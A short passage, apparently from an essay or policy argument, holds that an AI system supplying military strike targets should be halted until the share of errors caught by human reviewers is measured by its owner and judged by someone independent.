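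If an error could kill people and nobody has measured how many errors the reviewers catch, the system should immediately stop supplying targets for approval. It could still do work in which a mistake leads only to another check, such as flagging old records or looking for schools near a planned strike. The system's owner should have to produce the measurement, since outsiders rarely can, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the system should decide whether the result is good enough.
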